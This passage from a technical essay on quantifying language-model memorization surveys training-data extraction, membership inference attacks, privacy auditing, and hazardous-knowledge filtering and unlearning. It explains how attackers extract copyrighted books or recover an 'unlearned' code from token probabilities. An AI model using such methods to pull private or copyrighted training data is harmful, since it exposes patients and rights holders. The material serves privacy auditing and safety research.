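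They first had to remove quotations from the newer books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. The table gives the share of each older book that lies in passages above the threshold, and the share that remains if the threshold is 100,000 times as high:

| Book | Threshold | Codelength at the threshold | Share of the book above it | Share above the stricter threshold |
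|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 70 bits | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 90 bits | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 bits | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | 80 bits | almost none | almost none |

A probability as low as 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage can be evidence of memorization. It equals about 70 bits, or 1.4 bits per token, which corresponds to giving each token a probability of about 0.38. A model rarely predicts 50 tokens of an unfamiliar novel that well, and Llama 3.1 never did so for Dan Brown's own prose in his newer book.

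At a thousand attempts per second, sampling a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text extractably memorized only if its probability exceeds the threshold and an attacker could obtain it with a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Those passages have codelengths of at most 15 bits.

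Beam search, an alternative to sampling, extracts text from a model by keeping many promising continuations at once and extending them step by step. Using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including 1.8% of the book that would not have appeared in 100,000 samples. A long codelength is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a passage is to extract.

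A passage's distance below the threshold is a lower limit on the number of memorized bits, provided the older book contains nothing more predictable than the newer one does. Suppose a passage from *The Da Vinci Code*, the older book, has a codelength of 60 bits, 10 fewer than the threshold. The threshold comes from the most predictable passage in the newer book, and an ordinary passage might take 140 bits without memorization. The model could then have memorized 80 bits rather than 10.

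That condition may not hold, and these thresholds don't guarantee any particular false positive rate. Neighboring windows share most of their text, so they are not independent, and each threshold depends on a single passage in one book. Cooper and colleagues also left quotations in the older books. If Dan Brown quotes a famous text, the model may have learned it elsewhere, so the percentages measure how much of the book's text the model has memorized from any source, not just from the book itself.

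### Generalization as an explanation for extraction

Morris and colleagues are more skeptical about extraction. They infer that all successful extraction from a large enough deduplicated dataset is due to generalization. In their experiments with deduplicated FineWeb passages, they also gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it completed the other 32. Models trained on a very small set completed every passage correctly. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for 10,000 passages the models had never seen.

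Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen passages may have included near-duplicates of training text, and that completing those would be a sign of memorization, not generalization. They also argue that a negative result from one extraction method is not evidence of what a calibrated test using another method would find.

Nobody has counted the near-duplicates in this experiment, so it is unclear how much they matter. The second objection is stronger. Suppose training lowers the codelength of a 32-token ending from 100 bits to 40. Greedy decoding would probably still get at least one token wrong, so the extraction rate would not change, even though the model has memorized 60 bits. Some of Morris and colleagues' own experiments support this objection. No passage was extractable in them, but a simple test could still tell training passages from unseen ones with an F1 score of 0.97, where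 1 is perfect.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, each passage appeared only once in the training set, whereas popular novels and Wikipedia entries may appear in many places on the web. So greedy extraction could easily find only generalization in the first case and a great deal of memorization in the second. Generalization may also be enough to explain a dataset's average extraction rate even if the model has memorized a few passages whose probabilities are far above those of the controls.

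### Adversarial compression

In 2024, Schwarzschild and others proposed a different criterion, the adversarial compression ratio. A search algorithm looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a given text. If the prompt has fewer tokens than the text, the text counts as memorized. The prompt usually isn't readable.

Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They found a 14-token prompt that produced this 17-token sentence. They then tried a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. A 22-token prompt produced its 23 tokens, so this sentence would also count as memorized under the criterion.

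The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of its words, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario". The method allows the search to copy parts of the target text into the prompt.

Counting tokens also hides how much information a prompt can carry. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one freely chosen token can carry up to 15 bits, and 22 tokens up to 329 bits. An ordinary language model that needed 3 bits per token could encode Brunson's remark in 69 bits. A prompt can therefore be shorter than the text in tokens but much longer in bits. To show that the model saves any bits, an evaluator would have to add the bits in the prompt to the codelength of the text given that prompt, then compare the total with the text's codelength under a reference model.

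The Brunson example shows that false positives are possible, but not how common they are. It is a single sentence, and Cooper and colleagues relaxed the condition for success from an exact greedy match to an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, because 11 of their 16 runs with the original code had found prompts that did not reproduce the text. The original paper found no false positives when it tested random strings and recent news sentences, but it used different models for those tests than for its main results.

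### Whole books and deployed models

In the most striking extraction result so far, Cooper reports that he and his co-authors extracted the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B almost word for word in one continuous run. No plausible baseline of predictability could explain a match that long.

He is much more critical of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The procedure was as follows:

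- Fine-tune the model on books by one author, leaving out the book to be tested.
- Split the test book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words, and have GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each, about half as long as the excerpt.
- Ask the fine-tuned model 100 times to turn each summary into a full passage in the author's style.
- Mark every run of five or more words that appears both in any of these outputs and anywhere in the book. The result is the share of the book's words that end up marked.

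Cooper's main objection is that five words are too few. Extraction research normally requires at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs of 400 words each, about 100 times as much text as the book. These outputs contain 12 million places where a five-word phrase could start. A phrase with a one in 12 million chance (23.5 bits) of appearing at any given place would therefore appear once on average even if the model had never seen the book, and many ordinary phrases are more common than that.

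The summaries may also give away the wording. The researchers discarded matching runs of five words that already appeared in the prompt, but a model can rebuild a phrase from words scattered through a summary. They did not repeat the experiment with books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much of the 85–90% came from such effects. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal large amounts of memorized text in deployed models. Cooper cites an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT made it reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles.

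These measurements have legal consequences. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than 100 pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training images. Lemley and Cooper expect that copyright law will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. If so, codelength would matter more in court than the number of memorized bits. A model would probably not count as containing a copy of a paragraph with a codelength of 60 bits, even if it had memorized 80 bits of that paragraph.

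#### Ordinary use

Extraction attacks show what a determined person can get out of a model, which may differ greatly from what ordinary users see. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two for three models, including OLMo 3 32B, by searching each model's complete training data for every output.

When the prompt was the opening of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of the outputs were at least 50 tokens long and matched training text in full. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% did. But in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with no prompt or only one common word as they did with the openings. Most of this text was software licenses, code and templates that appear many times in the training data.

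Finding a model's output in the training data proves that the text was there, but not that the model memorized it. Many of the shorter full matches were phrases such as "Thank you!", which any model might produce. A company that wants to know what its users will see can rely on checking random outputs this way. But a low average match rate offers little reassurance about a patient's letter that appears only once in the training data, because 10,000 random outputs would probably miss it even if the right opening produced it every time.

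### Extraction after quantization

Developers often quantize a model before release, meaning they round its weights to fewer bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments, rounding to 4 bits removed about two-thirds of the stored information. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested whether quantization also prevents extraction. He used three small Pythia models, for which researchers have published lists of memorized 64-token sequences, and gave each model the first half of a sequence to complete.

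The table shows the effect of NF4, a common 4-bit format. The last column converts Sasi's perplexity figures, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, into the average increase in codelength on text from the same collection as the training data:

| Parameters | Sequences reproduced before rounding | After rounding to 4 bits | Share that survived | Extra codelength per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
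| 160 million | 75.6% | 29.4% | 39% | 0.50 bits |
| 410 million | 83.4% | 22.8% | 27% | 0.79 bits |
| 1 billion | 83.0% | 59.6% | 72% | 0.06 bits |

With 8-bit weights, all three models still reproduced at least 97% of the sequences they had reproduced before quantization. Sasi concludes that quantization is not a privacy defense, and the result for the largest model supports this. He also writes that the surviving share grows with model size, but it was 39% for the smallest model, 27% for the middle one and 72% for the largest. Three models, none with more than a billion parameters, are too few to establish a trend.

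The rounding may have removed even less than these figures suggest. An exact match fails if one token changes, and greedy decoding then continues from the wrong token. If rounding lowers the probability of a single token from 0.6 to 0.4 and another token overtakes it, the sequence counts as forgotten, even though its codelength grew by only 0.6 bits. Measuring the codelength of each sequence before and after rounding would show how many memorized bits were lost.

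### Why a failed attack does not show absence

Every extraction result depends on the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) computed the probability of 32-token endings of 50,000 web passages under three chat models, first given only the passage's own opening, then with a related or unrelated document placed before that opening. They counted an ending as extractable if its codelength was below 23 bits, a limit they chose themselves and did not check against controls.

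Adding a document made some endings unextractable and others newly extractable. Most of these endings were close to the limit. The added document made less difference with 128-token openings than with 32-token openings. An evaluator who tests only bare openings will therefore miss some text that a user of a document-search chatbot could obtain.

The way a model generates text also affects how much training text can be extracted. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Using more, smaller steps made the same model more likely to recover a training text exactly. A test with few steps could therefore miss text that more steps would recover.

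Developers sometimes acknowledge that their extraction tests may miss memorized text. *Mimir* (2026), which describes a language model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, reports no evidence that the model systematically reproduces long, distinctive passages, but notes that other prompts, longer openings or different decoding methods might extract more.

An evaluator can use a failed attack to put an upper limit on what the model has memorized, as measured with the prompt tested. Suppose the clinic prompts its model with "The code for the clinic's drug cabinet is" and samples 10,000 answers, and none contains the right code. With 95% confidence, the probability of the code after this prompt is below 3 in 10,000, so its codelength is at least 11.7 bits. A blind guess corresponds to 19.9 bits, so the model could still have memorized up to 8.2 bits of the code. Reading the token probabilities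 would give the exact codelength for this prompt in a single pass, but the model could still output the whole code after a different prompt, such as one that begins with the clinic's letterhead.

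## What membership inference shows, and why it is not a count of content

A clinic that suspects a developer of training on one of its patient letters does not need to make the model recite the letter. It already has the text, so it can ask whether the model predicts this letter better than it would have without training on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the test as a game:

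- A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records.
- The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a new one from the same source.
- The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and answers "in" or "out".

The secret in this game is the result of the coin flip. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Farokhi and Kaafar, 2020) measures leakage as the mutual information between the weights and whether the record was in the training data. This is at most 1 bit, whether the record is a six-digit code or a 50-page medical file. The maximum is lower if members are rare. If only one candidate record in 500 was in the training data, the maximum is 0.02 bits, which is the entropy of the answer before anyone looks at the model.

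### Loss thresholds and reference models

The simplest attack classifies a record as training data if its log-loss, and therefore its codelength, is below a fixed threshold. Training shortens the codelengths of training records, so they tend to fall below the threshold. But *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that some texts are easy for any model to predict. A standard appointment reminder may have a short codelength even if the model was not trained on it.

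Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on an image classifier, and it was right for 60% of the images overall. It was right for all of the 1% with the highest loss, so a high loss was good evidence that an image was not in the training data. But it was right for only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, so a low loss was almost no evidence of membership.

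Stronger attacks judge each record against its own baseline. The best known is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced:

- Train many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have seen the record and others have not.
- Compute the record's loss under each reference model. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that saw the record and another to the losses from models that did not.
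- Compute the record's loss under the tested model, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio is evidence of membership.

Suppose a letter takes 300 bits on average under models that never saw it and 280 bits under models that did, with a standard deviation of 10 bits in each group. If it takes 275 bits under the tested model, the likelihood ratio is 20, which is 4.3 bits of evidence for membership. If the standard deviation were 40 bits, the ratio would be only 1.2, or 0.3 bits of evidence. The number of memorized bits is 25 in both cases, because that is how many fewer bits the letter takes under the tested model than under the average model that never saw it. The evidence is weaker in the second case because a saving of that size is less unusual.

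### One attack in three measures

Two rates describe how well an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags as members. For example, an attack might flag 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members. We assume here that a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member.

- A member is 100 times as likely to be flagged as a non-member, so a flag carries log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of evidence. It turns even odds into odds of 100 to 1.
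- The mutual information between the flag and the true answer is about 0.05 bits. The attack flags only one record in 20, and the others stay close to even odds.
- The best guess is "in" for flagged records and "out" for the rest. It is right 54.95% of the time, compared with 50% without the model, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.14 bits.

The 6.6 bits can exceed the 1-bit limit because they measure a change in the odds of membership, not the information gained about the answer. The same flag is still useful when members are rare, but it may not make membership likely. If only one candidate in 1,000 is a member, the flag raises the probability of membership from 0.1% to 9%.

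Now compare a second attack that flags 54.95% of members and 45.05% of non-members:

| Measure | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 54.95% | 54.95% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.05 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Evidence from a flag | 6.6 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Probability that a flagged record is a member | 99% | 55% |

When members and non-members are equally likely, min-entropy leakage depends only on the share of correct answers, so it is the same for both attacks. But the first attack exposes some people almost with certainty, while the second exposes nobody. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The loss threshold that was right for 60% of images found no members at that rate. Carlini and colleagues also object to AUC because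 it averages over false-positive rates far too high to be useful to an attacker.

### Testing a privacy guarantee from below

The same two rates give a lower limit on ε, the parameter of differential privacy. Consider the set of all possible weights for which the attack would flag a particular record. If the record is in the training data, the chance that training ends in this set is the true-positive rate. If it is not, the chance is the false-positive rate. The definition of differential privacy therefore requires:

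true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With rates of 10% and 0.1% and a δ of zero, e^ε must be at least 100, so ε must be at least 4.6.

Privacy accounting gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack gives a lower limit. Google's VaultGemma, for example, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each training sequence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack should identify more than about 0.74% of those sequences. If an auditor identified 10%, the guarantee would not hold, perhaps because of a programming error or duplicated sequences. If the auditor identified only 0.2%, the attack would show that ε is at least about 0.7. The true value could be anywhere between 0.7 and 2, because a better attack might exist.

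The lower limit also depends on how many records the auditor tests. If an auditor flags 100 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members, the measured rates are again 10% and 0.1%. But a single false positive is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.56%, so with 95% confidence the result supports only ε ≥ 2.7. With 100,000 records of each kind and the same rates, it would support ε ≥ 4.4. Both figures assume independent results, which is doubtful for records from a single training run.

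Auditors can often raise the lower bound by planting unusual records in the training data. Plain membership inference requires no change to that data, and Carlini and colleagues describe it as by far the most common way to audit a model.

For a random six-digit cabinet code, an ε of 4.6 allows a min-entropy leakage of up to 6.6 bits. A thief could in principle reach this limit by using the first attack to test a million versions of the clinic's record, one for each code. The attack would flag about 1,000 false versions and, 10% of the time, the true one. A random pick from the flagged codes would be right about one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as a blind guess.

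This works only if the attack rejects versions with a wrong code as reliably as it rejects unrelated records. If the model has memorized the sentence but not the digits, the attack may flag all million versions, and the thief learns nothing about the code. An audit that measures the attack's false-positive rate on unrelated records therefore does not show that any of the code has leaked.

### A scaling law for loss thresholds

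Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimate to predict when the loss threshold stops working. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that are members with the share of members that the attack flags. On their deduplicated web text, the score fell along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grew, from close to 1 when the dataset was small compared with the model's capacity to 0.5, the score for random guessing.

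They fitted the curve to small models, then used it to choose dataset sizes for two larger ones. The third column below divides each model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, by the number of 64-token passages in its training data:

| Parameters | Training passages | Capacity per passage | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.546 |
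| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 |

The predictions were accurate at both ends of the curve but too high in the middle, where the curve is steepest. The middle scores are also hard to interpret, because an attack that flags every passage would score 0.67.

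Even when the model had room to store 33 bits about each passage, the attack barely beat random guessing. Ordinary passages vary so much in predictability that a difference of this size is easy to miss. Random token sequences are all equally hard to predict, and the attack's score on them never fell below 0.54.

For models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which Morris and colleagues say includes all contemporary language models, the law predicts a score of 0.5. This prediction is for the average passage, in data without duplicates, under one weak attack. An attack could still find a letter that appeared 50 times or a record that is unusually easy to memorize.

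Morris and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.97 in cases where they could not extract any passage. These cases are near the top of the same curve.

### Stronger attacks on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute for language models because each reference model requires a separate training run. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to measure how much the extra compute improves the attack. They attacked models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over 20 tokens per parameter, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

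The AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, with no steady trend by model size. In Morris and colleagues' tests, the loss threshold was already close to guessing at 7 tokens per parameter, so reference models seem to recover evidence that a simple threshold misses. Repetition made the attack more successful. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half of the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

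In an attack on a model with 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues then examined the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members, so being on the list provided about 1.3 bits of evidence of membership. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken an attacker about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The researchers found no correlation between how easily they could identify a record as a member and how easily they could extract it.

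*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* gives the clearest comparison between memorized bits and membership. The researchers matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. They then repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents added. The model from the developer's original run served as the reference.

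Training on a document once shortened its codelength by an average of 0.032 bits per token, with similar figures for all kinds of real text. At roughly this rate, the saving would be about 330 bits for a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens and about 10 bits for a forum post of 300 tokens. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, with a separate threshold for each kind of document, the attack identified 52% of Stack Exchange posts and only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. The per-token saving varied much more among the papers, so a typical saving stood out less. An evaluator who used detection rates to measure stored content would conclude that the model held more about the posts than about the papers.

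### InfoRMIA

Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, propose an attack whose score is itself in bits. An earlier attack, RMIA, compares a record with many other texts and counts how many of them it beats. Their version, InfoRMIA, replaces the count with:

score = log₂(p(x | θ) / p(x)) + D

Here p(x | θ) is the probability of the record x under the tested model θ, and p(x) is its average probability under the reference models. The first term is therefore the number of memorized bits. D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how much the tested model's predictions for the other texts differ from those of the reference models. For a single tested model, D is the same for every record, so InfoRMIA ranks records by memorized bits.

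Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles and attacked it with four reference models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, InfoRMIA identified 12% of members, LiRA 1.8% and RMIA 1.6%. The AUCs were all between 0.86 and 0.88. Four reference models are few for LiRA, which has to estimate the spread of the losses from them. Hayes and colleagues, who used 128 in their main experiments, found LiRA more effective than RMIA.

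Although the score is in bits, it does not directly measure the evidence for membership, because its derivation applies Bayes' rule as if the record were a sample from the model. As the example of the 275-bit letter shows, a score of 25 bits does not mean that the odds of membership have risen by a factor of 2²⁵. To interpret the score, an evaluator has to find out how often non-members score as high.

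Tao and Shokri also calculate a score for each token. They tested this on invented personal records with the private details labeled. A record's overall score was only weakly related to the scores of its private tokens, and private tokens scored slightly lower on average than other tokens. Two of the ten records with the highest scores contained no private details. A patient letter could likewise get a high score because the model has memorized its unusual letterhead.

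On the pretrained Pythia models, InfoRMIA with averaged token scores identified 15% to 21% of code files from GitHub at a false-positive rate of 1%, but at most 1.7% of texts from any other source. Tao and Shokri's reference model was a Pythia model after a single training step, which is far too weak to separate memorization from general learning.

### Members and non-members that differ in other ways

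A test of an attack is valid only if members and non-members can't be told apart without the model. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Das and others trained a classifier on the words in these articles, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack on the benchmark. A flag from this classifier carries 4.2 bits of evidence, none of which comes from the model under test.

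Drawing members and non-members from the same collection does not always solve the problem. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced MIMIR, the benchmark that Tao and Shokri used for the Pythia models. MIMIR excludes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, so the remaining ones are more unusual than the members. Wang and colleagues report that a classifier based only on words reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of the benchmark. Some of InfoRMIA's success on GitHub code may therefore not come from memorization.

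Wang and colleagues propose a cleaner test for models with a public training order. They take a checkpoint saved partway through training and treat text the model had seen by then as members and text it saw later as non-members. Because the developer shuffled the data before training, the two groups should be alike, and classifiers without access to the model did no better than chance at telling them apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above 0.5.

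With a standard error of 0.013, this experiment could easily miss a small effect. The OLMo 2 experiment ran the same kind of test on about 4,800 pairs of documents and found an AUC of 0.519 for attacks based on codelength alone. That small advantage over chance is real but has no practical use against a single document.

Membership inference needs comparable non-members even with a good reference model. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on other arXiv papers shortened the encoding of held-out arXiv papers by 0.061 bits per token, more than the 0.033 bits per token from training on a paper itself. When the researchers tested groups of 13 held-out papers against Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

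### What each attack can establish

Membership inference can show that a developer used a record even if no prompt will make the model produce it. A patient who refused consent may need to prove only this. Membership can also be sensitive itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, a single bit confirming that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

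The evidence is much stronger for a collection than for one document. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the chosen documents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To run this test, a publisher would need comparable articles that the developer did not use and a reference model close to the tested one. When the only reference was the checkpoint from before the last training stage, the test needed 87 pairs. Later training does not necessarily remove the evidence. After the researchers turned the model into a chatbot with the developer's own method, 89% of the average saving remained.

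Extraction can give an attacker text they did not already have, which membership inference alone cannot do. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage and extraction as a stronger attack. Extraction can show that a passage is in the weights, but not necessarily which document the model learned it from.

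A negative membership result is weak evidence that the model lacks the content. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a lightly edited text may keep its sensitive information but no longer match the original. If a developer paraphrased a patient's letter before training, the letter is not a member of the training set, but the model may still have stored the diagnosis. A model that never saw one laboratory's protocol for a dangerous procedure may have learned the same steps from a textbook. An evaluator worried about those steps has to test whether the model can supply them, even if every membership test on the protocol comes back negative.

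## Checking what remains of hazardous or private data after filtering or unlearning

Unlike a cabinet code, hazardous knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure that could help someone cause harm, doesn't have one right value and a known number of alternatives. The same step can appear in a research paper, a lecture or a forum post, in English or in Hindi, so an evaluator who measures the codelength of one wording may miss what the model would write in another. A model can also infer part of a procedure from ordinary science, just as it can calculate the digits of 2¹⁰⁰, so a short codelength may not result from training on the hazardous text.

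The number of bits a model retains is also a poor measure of how dangerous the retained information is. If a paper compares four methods and only one works, naming that method takes 2 bits. A malicious reader may gain more from those 2 bits than from the thousands of bits in the paper's introduction.

### Test questions in place of exact recall

The same fact can be worded in many ways, so an evaluator can test what an observer could learn from the model, regardless of the words in which the model stored it. In g-leakage terms, the observer's actions are the answers to a set of test questions, and the gain is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

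Suppose the model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so the model is 2.8 times as likely to be right. In min-entropy terms, this is 1.5 bits per question out of a possible 2. If a second model, trained in the same way but without the hazardous documents, answers 30% correctly, the first model's advantage over it is log₂(0.70/0.30), or 1.2 bits per question.

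The reference model is the better baseline for judging what the documents contributed, because the five percentage points between 25% and 30% come from ordinary science or from clues in the options and would remain even if every hazardous document were deleted. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, use the term marginal information for what the removed data adds to the data that stays. In their example, a developer has licensed a *Washington Post* article but not a *New York Times* article about the same event. They argue that the model should lose the phrasing of the *Times* article and keep the facts that both newspapers reported. A developer deciding whether to release a model should still consider the full 70%, because a malicious user benefits from a right answer wherever the model learned it.

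A reference model can also be wrong. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) point out that the retained data may contain related information, and that a different training recipe would give a different reference. They also found that MMBench, a set of questions about images, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. After a random split, about half of the questions to be forgotten also appear in the retained data, so a reference trained on that data would make the difference in bits too small.

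The conversion into bits also depends on the number of answer options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Its leakage is 1.5 bits per question with four options and 2.7 with ten, although its knowledge is the same.

The evaluator can give some questions a higher gain so that the score reflects danger as well as knowledge. Suppose that ten of 100 questions concern critical steps and are worth 20 points each, while the others are worth one point. A reference that gets 30% of both kinds right earns 87 points. Two models each answer 75 questions correctly, which is 1.3 bits per question against the reference. If one of them gets three critical questions right, it earns 132 points, a g-leakage of 0.6 bits. If the other gets all ten right, it earns 265 points, or 1.6 bits. The result therefore depends on the weights, which someone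 with knowledge of the field has to choose.

### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

Developers can try to keep hazardous documents out of training altogether. Text that never reaches the training run cannot put any bits into the weights, provided that no copies or paraphrases slip through. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how the researchers filtered the data:

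- A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, which was true of about nine in ten.
- The strong filter removed all the other documents, amounting to 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the last stage.
- The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the last stage, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned the ones it rated as harmless, so that only 5.0% were lost.

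The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

Random guessing is a poor baseline for this test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which counts as 0.9 bits per question but takes no knowledge of biology. To find the questions with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the answer options. All three picked the right answer to 405 questions, leaving 868 that were more robust. In a separate version of the test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer on its own, without showing it the options together.

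The table converts their scores into bits per question, once against blind guessing and once against the model with the weak filter:

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Weak filter | Bits against 25% | Bits against the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 41.2% | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| With shortcuts | 73.3% | 56.8% | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Robust | 43.2% | 33.9% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 0.54 | 0.44 |

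The unfiltered model's knowledge measures between 0.5 and 1.6 bits per question relative to blind guessing, depending on the questions, but about 0.4 bits relative to the filtered model whichever questions are used. Shortcuts help both models, so most of their effect cancels out when the two are compared.

Filtering did not reduce the model's general ability. Both models scored about 45% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the filtered model's average over four general tests was 1.8 percentage points higher. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests probably does not explain the gap on WMDP-Bio either. When the researchers trained both models on about 99,000 documents containing multiple-choice questions, each gained about 2 points on the robust set.

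The filtered model still got 34% of the robust questions right. It may have inferred some answers from ordinary biology, used shortcuts that the other three models missed, or learned from documents that passed the filter. It was close to chance when each answer was scored separately, which suggests that much of its advantage over chance came from comparing the options.

Some leakage through a filter is hard to avoid. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be absent from their data. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the main obstacle is labeling so many documents accurately.

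Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. A search tool could supply the same kind of text.

### Stored information and usable information

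After training, developers can use machine unlearning, which adjusts the model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of the usual training updates to make that text less probable.

Suppose the clinic asks a developer to unlearn its cabinet code, 480917, to which the model gives a probability of 1/4. After heavy gradient ascent, the model gives this code a probability of one in a trillion and every other code about one in a million. The model will almost never print the code. Its codelength has risen from 2 bits to 39.9, so the count of memorized bits is now −19.9, and its exposure is 0 because it ranks last. But a thief who can read the token probabilities can score all million codes and pick the least probable one, so the weights still contain all 19.9 bits.

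Stored information is what an observer with unlimited skill and computing power could learn from the weights, and mutual information measures it on average. Usable information is what a given observer can extract with particular methods, such as asking questions, reading probabilities or retraining the model. Processing the weights can increase the usable information but not the stored information, by the data-processing inequality. When a model stops answering, we learn only that someone limited to asking questions can no longer use the information.

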